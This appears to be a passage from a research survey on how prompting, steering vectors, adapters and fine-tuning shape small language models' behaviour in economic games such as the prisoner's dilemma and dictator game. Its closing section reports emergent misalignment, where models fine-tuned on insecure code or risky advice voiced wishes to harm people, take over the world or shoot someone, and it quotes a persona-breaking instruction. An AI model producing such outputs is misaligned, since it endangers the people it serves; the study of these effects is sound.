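### Being generous and expecting generosity

A player may defect because it wants the larger payoff or because it expects the other player to defect. The move is the same in both cases, so conditional cooperation rates cannot distinguish the two reasons. Sun and Zhang tried to distinguish them inside the model by building two more vectors from answers that were optimistic or pessimistic about other people's altruism and forgiveness. They then reversed the games so that Qwen predicted the other player's move.

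The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original altruism vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own altruism and its expectations of others in partly separate ways. They compared the vectors only on predictions, which supports half of the claim. If the representations are partly separate, the expectation vectors should also change the model's own gifts less than the altruism vectors do.

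These distinctions would be most useful in a repeated game, where expectations change after every round. The experiment tested only one model, Qwen, and does not show whether a steered persona would last through a match. Some prompts described earlier rounds, but Qwen made only one decision each time.

### Emotions in models of up to 4 billion parameters

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) applied steering to many more models. Their main results cover 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They started with short descriptions of events that people had written and labelled with an emotion, kept those on which at least 80 per cent of raters agreed, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them in a uniform style. For each of six emotions (anger, happiness, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise), they contrasted the model's activations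 on texts with that emotion with its activations on texts with the other five. They used the main axis of these contrasts as the steering vector and added it throughout the middle third of the model's layers.

The models then made decisions in seven kinds of game. Five were the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, the ultimatum game, a sealed-bid auction and a bidding contest in which players are tempted to keep raising their bids to avoid a loss. The sixth was the stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating, but each must trust the other to join in. The seventh was the beauty contest, in which success depends on guessing what the others will guess. The researchers set the games in scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II, Diplomacy and various occupations.

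They calculated two scores from the decision without steering, y₀, and the decision under an emotion, yₑ:

size of shift = average of |yₑ − y₀| / R

shift in the human direction = average of d(yₑ − y₀) / R

R is the range of possible answers. The value of d is 1 if studies of people suggest that the emotion should raise the answer, −1 if they suggest that it should lower the answer, and 0 if there is no clear expectation. In a game with two options, the size of shift is the share of decisions that changed. The table gives averages over the emotions and games for models answering without written reasoning.

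| Model | Size of shift, emotion vectors | Size of shift, random vectors | Shift in the human direction, emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.346 | 0.349 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 4B | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.018 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 |

Random vectors moved decisions about as far as emotion vectors did in all 23 models in this study, with differences of at most 0.011. The size of the shift therefore mainly measures how easily a disturbance changes a model's decisions, and is not evidence that an emotion changed them.

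The direction of the shift is better evidence. Random vectors scored between −0.005 and 0.003 on this measure, while the emotion vectors reached 0.074. If every decision had two options and a clear expectation, that would mean about 15 in 100 of Llama 3.2 3B's decisions moved in the expected direction and 8 moved the other way. The true balance may be somewhat better, because 19 of the 42 combinations of game and emotion had no clear expectation and counted as 0. Even so, the emotion vectors gave little control over the models' decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model scored above 0.09 in this condition.

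The best results came from players deciding whether to accept an offer in the ultimatum game, where Zamba2 2.7B scored 0.332. The studies that Lin and colleagues reviewed found that people reject more offers when they feel angry, disgusted, afraid or sad. A model that rejected more offers under almost any disturbance would therefore also score well.

The steering may also not have induced the intended emotions. The researchers tested this by steering the Qwen 2.5 models one layer at a time and asking them which emotion they felt. At a strength of 1, anger became the preferred answer in 20 of 88 layers and happiness in 3, but the other four emotions never did. Even across all strengths, fear was preferred in only 7 layers. The main experiment steered many layers at once, at strengths of 0.6 to 1.5, which should have had a larger effect, but the researchers did not run this test in that setting.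 The way they built the vectors may be part of the problem. They centred the contrasts before finding their main axis, and if this subtracted the average contrast, it would have removed much of the difference between the target emotion and the others.

Writing out their reasoning first made 18 of the 23 models more sensitive to the emotion vectors. Tosato and colleagues similarly found that writing out reasoning first made questionnaire answers less stable. Lin and colleagues suggest that a small early bias builds up as the reasoning gets longer.

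These results also matter for the altruism experiment, because Sun and Zhang did not steer with random vectors. Disturbance alone is unlikely to have raised the average gift from $15 to $55, given the change from "utility" to "kind." But gifts also rose under strong negative steering, so disturbance may explain part of the increase. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much.

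### Traits trained into the weights

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas character training changes its weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya and colleagues also tested how well the 11 personas they trained into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B survived attempts to break them.

In one test, the researchers gave the models 500 prompts, each followed by an instruction to drop the persona. One such instruction told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to its real identity. There were eight of these instructions in all. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the persona from the answer, so a model that had returned to its default style would be hard to classify. Personas assigned by a system prompt often broke. Personas produced by steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas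 were the most robust on average.

Another test put an ordinary answer from the original model into the conversation, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". This imitates long dialogues, where earlier text in the default style can pull a model out of its role. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it makes no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models trained only on preferred and rejected answers, without the later training on texts about themselves, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The later training seems to make a persona harder to dislodge, at least for one turn.

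A judge model also rated the trained personas as more coherent. Excluding comparisons in which the order of the answers changed its verdict, it preferred them to steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A Llama model steered to be sarcastic, for example, answered a remark about vaccines with exaggerated mock praise in capital letters, followed by a long string of hyphenated words. The judge preferred trained personas to prompted ones in 89 per cent of cases for Llama and 93 per cent for Qwen, but only 57 per cent for Gemma. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the answers that the trained models learned to imitate.

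Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability, except in the malicious persona. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 per cent to 47.9 with the persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Both personas raised Qwen's score on another test, WinoGrande, by more than 10 points. The training clearly changed more than the model's manner, although its effect on overall ability was mixed.

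These tests mostly measure style, so it is unclear how a robust persona would affect play. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and protective versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own tone. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change in manner more than content. A loving persona might likewise make a model's apologies warmer without changing how often it defects.

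### Adding and reversing adapters

The weights of a trained trait can be treated like a vector, too. If one adapter changes the weights by ΔW₁ and another by ΔW₂, a researcher can combine them in chosen amounts:

W = W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

Setting s₁ to 0.5 should give half the trait, and setting it to −1 should reverse it. This is not guaranteed, because models are not linear, but the effects of small weight changes tend to add up.

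*Personality Vector* (2025) applied the idea to the Big Five by subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after training on a trait, then adding the difference to other models. *Persona Cartography* (2026) tested it with adapters in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, four of which are small or borderline small (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B). The researchers modified the pipeline from *Open Character Training* and trained ten adapters per model, one to raise and one to lower each trait.

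In general, a larger multiplier produced a stronger trait, a negative one reversed it, and two adapters together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, combining an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion gave scores on both traits close to those from each adapter alone. Scores on the other three traits were harder to predict. When the researchers combined five adapters, Llama retained its general knowledge reasonably well until the multipliers totalled about 2.

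There is much less evidence for the other five models, because only Llama went through the full evaluation of written answers. The others took a knowledge test and a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, and questionnaire answers are poor evidence of how a model behaves.

The researchers also trained a control adapter in the same way, but with instructions to leave all five traits alone. It still made Llama much more likely to apologise when a user wrongly corrected it, almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Without this control, the whole increase from the high-agreeableness adapter would have looked like an effect of agreeableness. The control serves the same purpose as the random vectors in the emotion study and the irrelevant role in a prompting experiment.

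Activation vectors allow similar arithmetic. *PERSONA* (2026) scales, adds and subtracts vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, and chooses the mixture as the conversation develops. It keeps the traits separate by using orthogonal vectors, which are at right angles to one another. In the earlier toy example, a second trait with the vector (1, 1) would not be orthogonal to altruism, so adding it would also raise the altruism score by 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 points.

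### Prompting, steering and adapters compared

In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues compared adapters, prompting and steering on the Big Five traits in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Adapters matched the requested personality most closely but reduced performance on other tasks. Prompting came close with very little loss in performance, and steering was competitive. Agreeableness, the trait closest to cooperation, was the hardest to change by prompting.

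| | Prompting | Steering | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Strong, but weakest for agreeableness | Competitive, and adjustable during use | Strongest match to the requested trait |
| Side effects | Little loss of ability | Incoherent answers at high strength | Varies from little change to clear losses |
| Persistence | Fades, and often breaks when challenged | Depends on the model | Most robust when challenged |
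| Small models tested in games | Yes | Yes | Not in the trait studies described here |

The studies' results differ most on the side effects of adapters. Handa and colleagues found a general loss of performance, while *Persona Cartography* found little loss at moderate strength. The two studies trained their adapters differently, and any ranking of the methods depends on how strongly each is applied. A weak adapter may do less damage than a strong steering vector only because it changes the persona less. A fair comparison would first adjust all three methods to produce the same amount of the trait, then measure what else had changed.

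How long a persona lasts depends partly on the method used to produce it. A prompt is text at the start of a growing context, so its influence can fade as the conversation gets longer. A steering vector acts on every new token and an adapter is part of the weights, so conversation length alone doesn't weaken either. *Persona Cartography* provides some evidence for this from 15-turn conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. A system prompt lowered the model's openness score at first, but the score drifted back towards its usual level. An adapter kept it low throughout, as did capping, a form of steering that limits how far the activations can move in one direction. Each condition had only about 20 conversations, and a game can last much longer than 15 turns.

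Much of this evidence comes from style, questionnaires and tests of knowledge, but the steering experiments by Sun and Zhang and by Lin and colleagues measured decisions in games, as did many of the studies of prompted roles. Neither *Open Character Training* nor *Persona Cartography* includes a game. The closest result for a trained trait comes from Liu and colleagues. Their Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose differently between machines with uncertain rewards, but the task had no other player to cooperate with or exploit.

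## Fine-tuning on a game and its effect on other strategic behaviour

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on one game, then check whether it plays other games differently. If it does, part of a model's persona could be a side effect of the last task it was trained on.

### What a before-and-after test needs

Researchers measure a model in a battery of games, train it on one of them, and then measure it again in all of them. They also give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on neutral data, because any further training can change how a model plays. The effect of the game is the difference between the two changes:

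effect = (game-trained copy after − before) − (neutral copy after − before)

Suppose a model gives away 30 per cent of its money in the dictator game. A copy trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives 12 per cent, a drop of 18 points, and a copy given neutral training gives 26 per cent, a drop of 4. The effect of training on the game is therefore −18 − (−4) = −14 points. Without the neutral copy, the researchers would have reported the full 18-point drop as the effect.

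Playing thousands of games with one trained copy of a model measures that copy precisely, but doesn't show whether training another copy the same way would give the same result. If the scores of separately trained copies have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between one game-trained copy and one neutral copy has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a difference of 14 points could be due to chance. With five copies of each kind, the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

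A real effect can still have several explanations. Fine-tuning may have made the model better at reading payoffs, changed its preferences, or taught it which answer to print. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model trained to defect.

| Test after training | Better reading of payoffs | More selfish preference | Learned label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, labels swapped | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
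| Game in which cooperating always pays more | Cooperates | Cooperates, if it understands the payoffs | Gives the trained label, whatever it means |
| Dictator game | Gives about as much as before | Gives less | No clear change |

The dictator game is useful here because it requires almost no calculation, so better reasoning alone probably doesn't explain why a model gives less after training.

### When the model learns a label

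Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with different rewards for different copies. A selfish copy's reward was its own payoff. One moral copy lost points if it defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and another's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.

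The two moral rewards could produce models with quite different behavioural profiles. With the usual payoffs, the players together get 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so a model rewarded with the total should cooperate whatever the other player does. The penalty applies only after the partner has cooperated. It encourages the model to bring P(C|CC) and P(C|DC) close to 1, but does not directly affect the two rates that follow a partner's defection.

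The researchers then tested the trained models in four other matrix games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. The selfish results are harder to interpret, because the selfish agent looked moral when the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions. The simplest explanation is that it kept printing the label that had earned it points, although that label now meant cooperation. If the researchers had kept the original labels in every game, the selfishness would have seemed to carry over too.

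The base model could not give legal answers, so there is no clean behavioural profile from before fine-tuning to compare against. Part of what fine-tuning taught it must have been how to give a legal answer. This problem should be worst in the smallest models, and a neutral control trained on general text wouldn't solve it. A better control would be trained on the same game prompts, with legal answers chosen at random.

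### From exploiting a partner to giving less

Training a model to exploit others seems to make it more selfish elsewhere. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its own payoff in an iterated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it the dictator game, a narcissism questionnaire and a measure of social value orientation, which is how a person weighs their own outcome against someone else's. It was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

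What a model learns from fine-tuning on a game depends on its opponent. Defecting earns a higher reward in every round against a player who always cooperates, but in a long game against tit-for-tat, a model trained on the same reward would learn to cooperate. Jiao and colleagues therefore taught their model to exploit a player who does not retaliate.

Like the partner in the fine-tuning game, the recipient in the dictator game can't retaliate. This makes the dictator result less surprising, since the model faced much the same situation under different rules. A stronger test of general selfishness would use a partner who can retaliate. A merely opportunistic model should cooperate with that partner, while one that has learned to defect everywhere should still defect.

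The evidence from the questionnaire is weaker, because prompting studies have found that a model's self-descriptions can change much more than its behaviour. The abstract compares the trained model only with the same model before training and mentions no neutral control. It doesn't give the model's name or size, so the finding may not hold for small models.

### Learning to argue for cooperation

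In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the best evidence of broad transfer in a model close to small in size. They used the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members take turns recommending a move and explaining why, then vote. Both teams gain 3 points if they both choose Black (cooperation) and lose 3 if they both choose Red (defection). If they choose differently, the team that chose Red gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10 in three of the rounds, which makes betrayal more tempting.

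The researchers had a much larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games set in five stories, including a pandemic and a dispute over climate policy. They kept only answers that chose cooperation and justified it by collective welfare, regardless of what the opponent had done, and they removed reasoning about retaliation. They then trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3 14B on the remaining text and tested the model in three versions of the game it had not seen, two of them with new stories.

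Teams of five unmodified models cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 95.6 per cent for teams of five trained models. As a control, Hsing and colleagues trained another adapter with identical settings on 10,607 examples of general reasoning, and teams using only that model cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds. Almost all of the change therefore came from the content of the training data.

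In the study's headline result, one trained model among four unmodified teammates raised cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. But one model from the general-reasoning control raised it to 41 per cent, so more than two-fifths of the increase appeared without any training on cooperation. The effect also depended on the story. In a separate set of runs, one trained model raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in a story about allocating computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in one about a trade war.

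The same training method can also teach defection. When the researchers trained a model on arguments for defecting and put it in a group of unmodified Llama 3.1 8B agents, the group's cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent. Training a Llama model to cooperate raised the rate from 62.7 to 97.0 per cent. Before training, Llama cooperated more than twice as often as Qwen in this game.

### The move to Sugarscape

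Hsing and colleagues then put the trained Qwen model into Sugarscape, a simulation it had not been trained on. In Sugarscape, 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and starve if they run out of either. Most agents need to trade to survive. They bargain in pairs, write a formal proposal, and then decide whether to honour it.

A prompt made all the agents exploiters, with strong self-interest and little regard for trust or fairness. In a population of trained models, 91.5 per cent of interactions ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6 per cent in a population of unmodified ones. The trained agents also lived longer than the unmodified agents (72.4 steps on average, compared with 44.3), and more of their deaths were from old age (85 per cent, compared with 13 per cent).

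The difference is too large to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain because the researchers did not run the general-reasoning control in Sugarscape. They therefore can't separate a cooperative preference from a more general effect of training. To complete a trade, two agents must write a usable proposal and agree on it, and a model may get better at this without becoming more inclined to cooperate. Counting how often each population broke agreements that both sides had accepted would measure preference more cleanly.

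Unmodified agents with a neutral prompt completed 34.8 per cent of their trades, so the instruction to exploit accounts for only a small part of the gap. The trained agents traded successfully even though they were prompted to act as exploiters. Hsing and colleagues present this as robust cooperation, but it could also mean that the agents had partly lost the ability to follow instructions. Hsing and colleagues found no loss in mathematics or programming, but tests of those skills would not detect a loss in instruction-following.

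They also argue that the training gave the agents a disposition that reshaped their beliefs. Each agent had an "identity leaning" score from −1 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic), which it could adjust after every interaction. The trained agents' scores rose from −0.8 by an average of 0.046, about 2 per cent of the scale, and the unmodified agents' by 0.002. The instructions tied the score to how fair each interaction seemed, so scores would tend to rise anyway in a population that completed more trades.

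When trained agents in the Red-Black Game could say only how they would vote, and not why, cooperation fell to between 38 and 50 per cent. Hsing and colleagues conclude that trained agents influence others by persuading them. But in teams of five with three or four trained agents, those agents have a majority. If they had all kept voting for Black, their team would have cooperated every time, yet the reported rate was 50 per cent. Either the trained agents voted differently when they could not give reasons, or the rate also counts an opposing team that mostly defected. If they voted differently, their preference for cooperation depends partly on writing out the arguments they learned.

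### Public goods and pairwise games

The effects of fine-tuning carry over from some games but not others. In *Pedagogical Games*, researchers fine-tuned models with explicit moral rewards on games described only in numbers, with no moral language. The training reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to the games. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not pairwise games of reciprocity, and only when the game's complexity matched the model's ability.

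The abstract does not explain the difference, but it may come from how the games are structured. In a pairwise game, a model can earn a good reward by reacting to its partner's last move, which is no help in an environment without a partner or a last move. In a public goods game, the player has to weigh a personal loss against a benefit to the group, and many actions outside games involve the same trade-off.

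This finding doesn't contradict the transfer that Tennant and colleagues found between pairwise games, because here the training and test environments differed much more. A rule about a partner's last move can help in another matrix game but be useless in a text-based environment. The finding is harder to reconcile with the Red-Black Game result, where training on a contest between two sides changed behaviour in a very different simulation. The training data may be one reason for the difference. Hsing and colleagues trained their model on written arguments about collective welfare, which it could repeat in a negotiation, while the models in *Pedagogical Games* had to learn a policy from numerical rewards.

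Matching the game to the model matters especially for small models. A model that cannot follow a public goods game will learn little from it, and one for which the game is trivial may learn only a shortcut. "Up to 35 per cent" is the best result, not the average, so a small model trained on an unsuitable game may show no change at all.

### Copying a larger model's answers

An early attempt to teach a small model strategy shows how easily a general tendency can be mistaken for understanding. Lore, Ilami and Heydari (2024), in *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency*, asked Llama 2 70B to play four games in five social settings, such as a meeting between chief executives or a conversation between friends. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, snowdrift (in which each player prefers to defect while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome)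 and Prisoner's Delight (in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does). The researchers collected 300 answers for each of the 20 combinations of game and setting, with the model explaining each choice, and used them to train Llama 2 7B with LoRA.

Before training, the small model mostly cooperated and took almost no notice of the game or the setting. The large one adapted to both. To measure how far training closed the gap, the researchers counted cooperative choices and calculated:

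improvement = 1 − (large − tuned) / (large − small)

The improvement score is the share of the gap between the small and large models that tuning closes. If the large model cooperates in 90 of 300 trials, the small one in 240 and the tuned one in 180, tuning narrows the gap from 150 trials to 90, so the improvement is 1 − 90/150 = 40 per cent. The score averaged 46 per cent for the trained combinations, 18 per cent for new settings and 28 per cent for new games.

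The formula is unstable when the two original models already behave alike. Suppose the large model cooperates 200 times and the small one 210. If the small model cooperates 190 times after tuning, the formula gives an improvement of 200 per cent, although the model is no closer to the large one than before. Sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of about 8 choices at these rates.

The "new games" were also the original four with every payoff doubled. Lore and colleagues reason that a strategically capable model should play them the same way, and the tuned model did, cooperating in 71 per cent of trials instead of 72. But a model that ignores the payoffs would also pass this test, and averaging the five settings for each original game suggests that the tuned model came close to ignoring them.

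| Game | Cooperation by the tuned Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Delight | 74% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 72% |
| Snowdrift | 71% |
| Stag hunt | 71% |

A selfish player who understood the payoffs would always cooperate in Prisoner's Delight and always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. The tuned model behaved almost the same in both. Its behaviour varied slightly with the setting, with the model cooperating in about 65 per cent of trials at the environmental conference and about 75 per cent among friends. In one case, the prisoner's dilemma between team members, training made it cooperate more, even though its teacher cooperated less than the untrained model.

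Only the final test used a different kind of game, a public goods game with its own setting. The tuned model contributed more than the untuned one, and the large model contributed most. The training did transfer, in that it changed behaviour in a game it had not covered. But the tuned model cooperated at a similar rate in all the other tests, so it had most likely learned a general tendency to cooperate. Llama 2 is now old, and newer models of the same size may learn finer distinctions from the same data.

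### One trained model for each of 15 games

Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, measured transfer much more systematically. They trained a separate copy of each of 49 open models on each of 15 games, then tested every copy on all 15, with 2,000 trials per combination. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and came from families such as Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The researchers didn't name the games in the prompts, and they randomised the letters that stood for the actions and the order of the actions, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same label, as the selfish Gemma had done.

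The training target was the Nash equilibrium of each game. In the prisoner's dilemma that means always defecting. In other games, the chosen equilibrium is mixed, so players should choose at random with certain probabilities. The error is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the target ones, and the transfer score compares the error before and after training on another game:

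transfer = log[(error before + c) / (error after + c)]

The constant c, about 0.003, keeps very small errors from producing enormous scores. Suppose an untrained model picks each option half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Its error is (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25. If training on another game raises its defection rate to 80 per cent, the error falls to 0.04 and the transfer score is log(0.253/0.043) = 1.77, using natural logarithms. If it lowers the defection rate to 20 per cent, the error rises to 0.64 and the score is −0.93.

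The pair of games accounted for 77.1 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, and the identity of the model for only 2.8 per cent. Most of the remaining 20.1 per cent came from differences in how individual models responded to particular pairs. The combination of the two games explained more of the pair's effect than either game alone, so a game cannot simply be called good or bad to train on.

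These figures show that models with up to 3 billion parameters tend to gain or lose from the same pairs of games. This doesn't mean that small models have similar personas, because every score measures a change from a model's own starting point, which removes differences in how the models played before training.

### What the best training games teach

To predict transfer, Caiata and colleagues described each game with two numbers. One is the entropy of the equilibrium:

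entropy = −Σ p log p / log n

Here p is the equilibrium probability of each action and n is the number of actions. The result is 0 if a player at equilibrium always chooses the same action and 1 if the player chooses all actions equally often. The other number measures whether a player's best reply depends on the opponent's choice. It is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better, and 1 in a stag hunt, where each player wants to match the other.

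When one game was left out of the data, these two numbers predicted its transfer scores better than a method that used only the games' names. That method is easy to beat, because a name provides no information about a game that isn't in the data, but several more elaborate descriptions from game theory failed to beat it.

Chicken, Entry Game and Pure Coordination were the best games to train on overall. In Pure Coordination, two players try to make matching choices, and the target is always to choose each option half the time. A model can learn this target without reading the payoffs, and the other tests also reward an even split.

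Suppose an untrained model always picks the letter it prefers, regardless of the payoffs. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, it will be right half the time by luck, with an error of 0, and wrong the other half, with an error of 1, so its average error is 0.5. If it learns to pick each letter with equal probability, the error falls to 0.25 and the transfer score is 0.69. In a game whose target is 50–50, the same change lowers the error from 0.25 to 0 and gives a score of 4.43. More than half of the 15 games have mixed targets, so part of the transfer from Pure Coordination may just be small models losing their preference for particular letters. Reporting how often each trained model chose the higher-paying option would help to distinguish this from better play.

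The prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise gave some of the highest transfer scores when a model was trained on one and played another. In all three, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Harmony, which has the same structure as Prisoner's Delight, has the same values for the two numbers because one action is always best there too, but there was no meaningful transfer between it and the other three games. Caiata and colleagues explain that the best action in Harmony is to cooperate, so the trained policies favour opposite actions.

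That explanation is incomplete, because the models saw the actions labelled with random letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". A model that had learned to find the better-paying action should still succeed in all four games, so the models must have learned something narrower. One rule that fits is to compare only what each action pays when the two players choose differently, and choose the higher-paying one. This rule picks defecting in all four games, which is the wrong choice in Harmony. Because the payoffs are symmetrical, the action it picks also leaves a player ahead of the other when their choices differ, so a model that followed the rule would look competitive as well as mistaken.

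Still, a model that consistently used this rule in Harmony would get clearly negative scores there, but Caiata and colleagues report no meaningful transfer. The models may have learned the rule only partly, or different models may have learned different rules. Either way, better scores within the cluster are not evidence that the models became better at strategy in general.

### Poker skill and poker style

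Training can also make a model better at a game while leaving it with a recognisable style. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of 11,000 poker positions and a training set of 560,000. The correct moves come from programs that calculate strategies no opponent can exploit. GPT-4 did best of the models tested without this training, getting 53.55 per cent right. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B improved markedly after training, and when differently trained versions played one another, those with higher test scores won more.

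GPT-4 nevertheless beat the researchers' fine-tuned model in a match, by 22.20 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.) Zhuang and colleagues take the match as evidence that simple supervised training has limits. Short poker matches are weak evidence of skill. If the standard deviation is about 100 big blinds per 100 hands, which is typical for this form of the game, a lead of that size is twice its standard error only after some 8,000 hands.

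The model's style could have become a weakness because of how the training set was built. The researchers selected positions where the ideal strategy uses one action more than half the time. In such a position, the ideal strategy might be to bet 60 per cent of the time and check the other 40, so that opponents can't infer the player's cards. A model trained to give the favoured answer may bet every time, so it would get full marks on the test but play predictably.

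The training examples for positions after the first shared cards were balanced so that each action appeared about equally often, because this gave the best results. If the ideal strategy is to bet in 30 per cent of those positions but half of the training examples show bets, the model may bet too often when its predictions are uncertain. An observer would call the model aggressive, although nobody had trained it to be. The examples from before the first shared cards included at most two raises, so an opponent who raises more often creates situations the model was not trained on.

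The researchers tested only poker, so their results don't show that a poker-trained model would behave differently in a dictator game. Nor does a higher betting rate in poker establish a general preference for risk. Adding a lottery choice and an auction to the tests before and after training would show whether the betting style extends beyond card games.

### When transfer occurs

The training method may influence how fine-tuning affects other behaviour. Outside games, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared methods in Qwen3 14B using only mathematical data. Models trained with reinforcement learning did well in other domains, while those trained on example answers often lost general abilities. The difference is less clear in games. Hsing and colleagues also trained Qwen3 14B on example answers and found that its behaviour changed greatly without any loss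 in mathematics or programming. The selfish Gemma was trained with reinforcement learning and seems to have learned little more than a label.

What the model has to do in the new game seems to matter more. Transfer is most likely when the new game rewards the same kind of choice, as in the three games where defecting is always better, or offers the same kind of opportunity, such as a partner who cannot retaliate. Written reasons may help the training transfer more widely, because a model can apply a reason like "this benefits everyone" to a trade as well as a vote.

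In most of these studies, the models seem to have carried over a tendency towards one kind of move, with little sign that they learned when that move is the better choice. Llama 2 7B cooperated almost equally often in games that call for opposite choices. The training data for the Red-Black Game deliberately excluded retaliation. Models trained to defect where defection is the better choice did not learn to cooperate where cooperation is better. This is still a change of persona, and arguably more worrying than a gain in skill, because the tendency remains when it no longer suits the game.

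Researchers could test this interpretation directly using conditional cooperation rates. The average of the four rates shows how much a model cooperates overall. The average of the two rates after the opponent cooperated, minus the average of the two after it defected, shows how strongly the model responds to its opponent. In this invented example, training on cooperative arguments changes both measures.

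| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Overall level | Response to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The trained model cooperates far more, but its choices now barely depend on what its opponent does. It would appear successful with cooperative partners but lose nearly every round to an exploiter. A model that had learned strategy should respond to its opponent at least as much as it did before training. No study described here reports both the cooperation rate and the response to the opponent, before and after training, for a small model. An adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model and a few hundred games against varied scripted opponents would be enough to calculate them.

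## Fine-tuning on tasks that are not games

Most people who fine-tune a small model want it to write code, answer medical questions or refuse dangerous requests. These tasks have no opponent and no payoffs, so if the model cooperates less in games afterwards, the change is a side effect.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to other questions included wishes to harm people and take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not show the effect.

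In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training Qwen 2.5 14B, which is at the upper end of the small size range, on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

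The coherence condition excludes nonsensical answers from the misaligned count, but it makes the misalignment rate hard to interpret without the share of incoherent answers. If 10 of 100 answers are misaligned and 40 are incoherent, the rate is 10 per cent of all answers but 17 per cent of the coherent ones.

Training on insecure code has much less effect on small models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and a second copy of each on secure code. They compared how the two copies completed 240 unfinished sentences, and repeated the experiment with a second random seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) and Qwen3 235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code both times. In Qwen3 4B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was close to zero.

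One of the sentences began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The completion from DeepSeek's secure copy described ending the friendship, while the one from its insecure copy described threatening and shooting the person. The betrayal resembles an opponent's first defection in a game, but a violent completion doesn't show which move the model would choose in one.

The small models did change in other ways. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B less truthful than fine-tuning on secure code did with both seeds, and the instruction-tuned version less truthful with one seed. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models more misaligned, including the smallest. The medical result is weaker evidence of a broad change because many of the test sentences were about safety and harm, as was the medical data.

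Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data produced misalignment rates of 0 to 9 per cent in Qwen3 8B and about 42 per cent in Qwen3 32B. The smaller model's low rate could mean that it stayed aligned or that training made it less coherent. The share of incoherent answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

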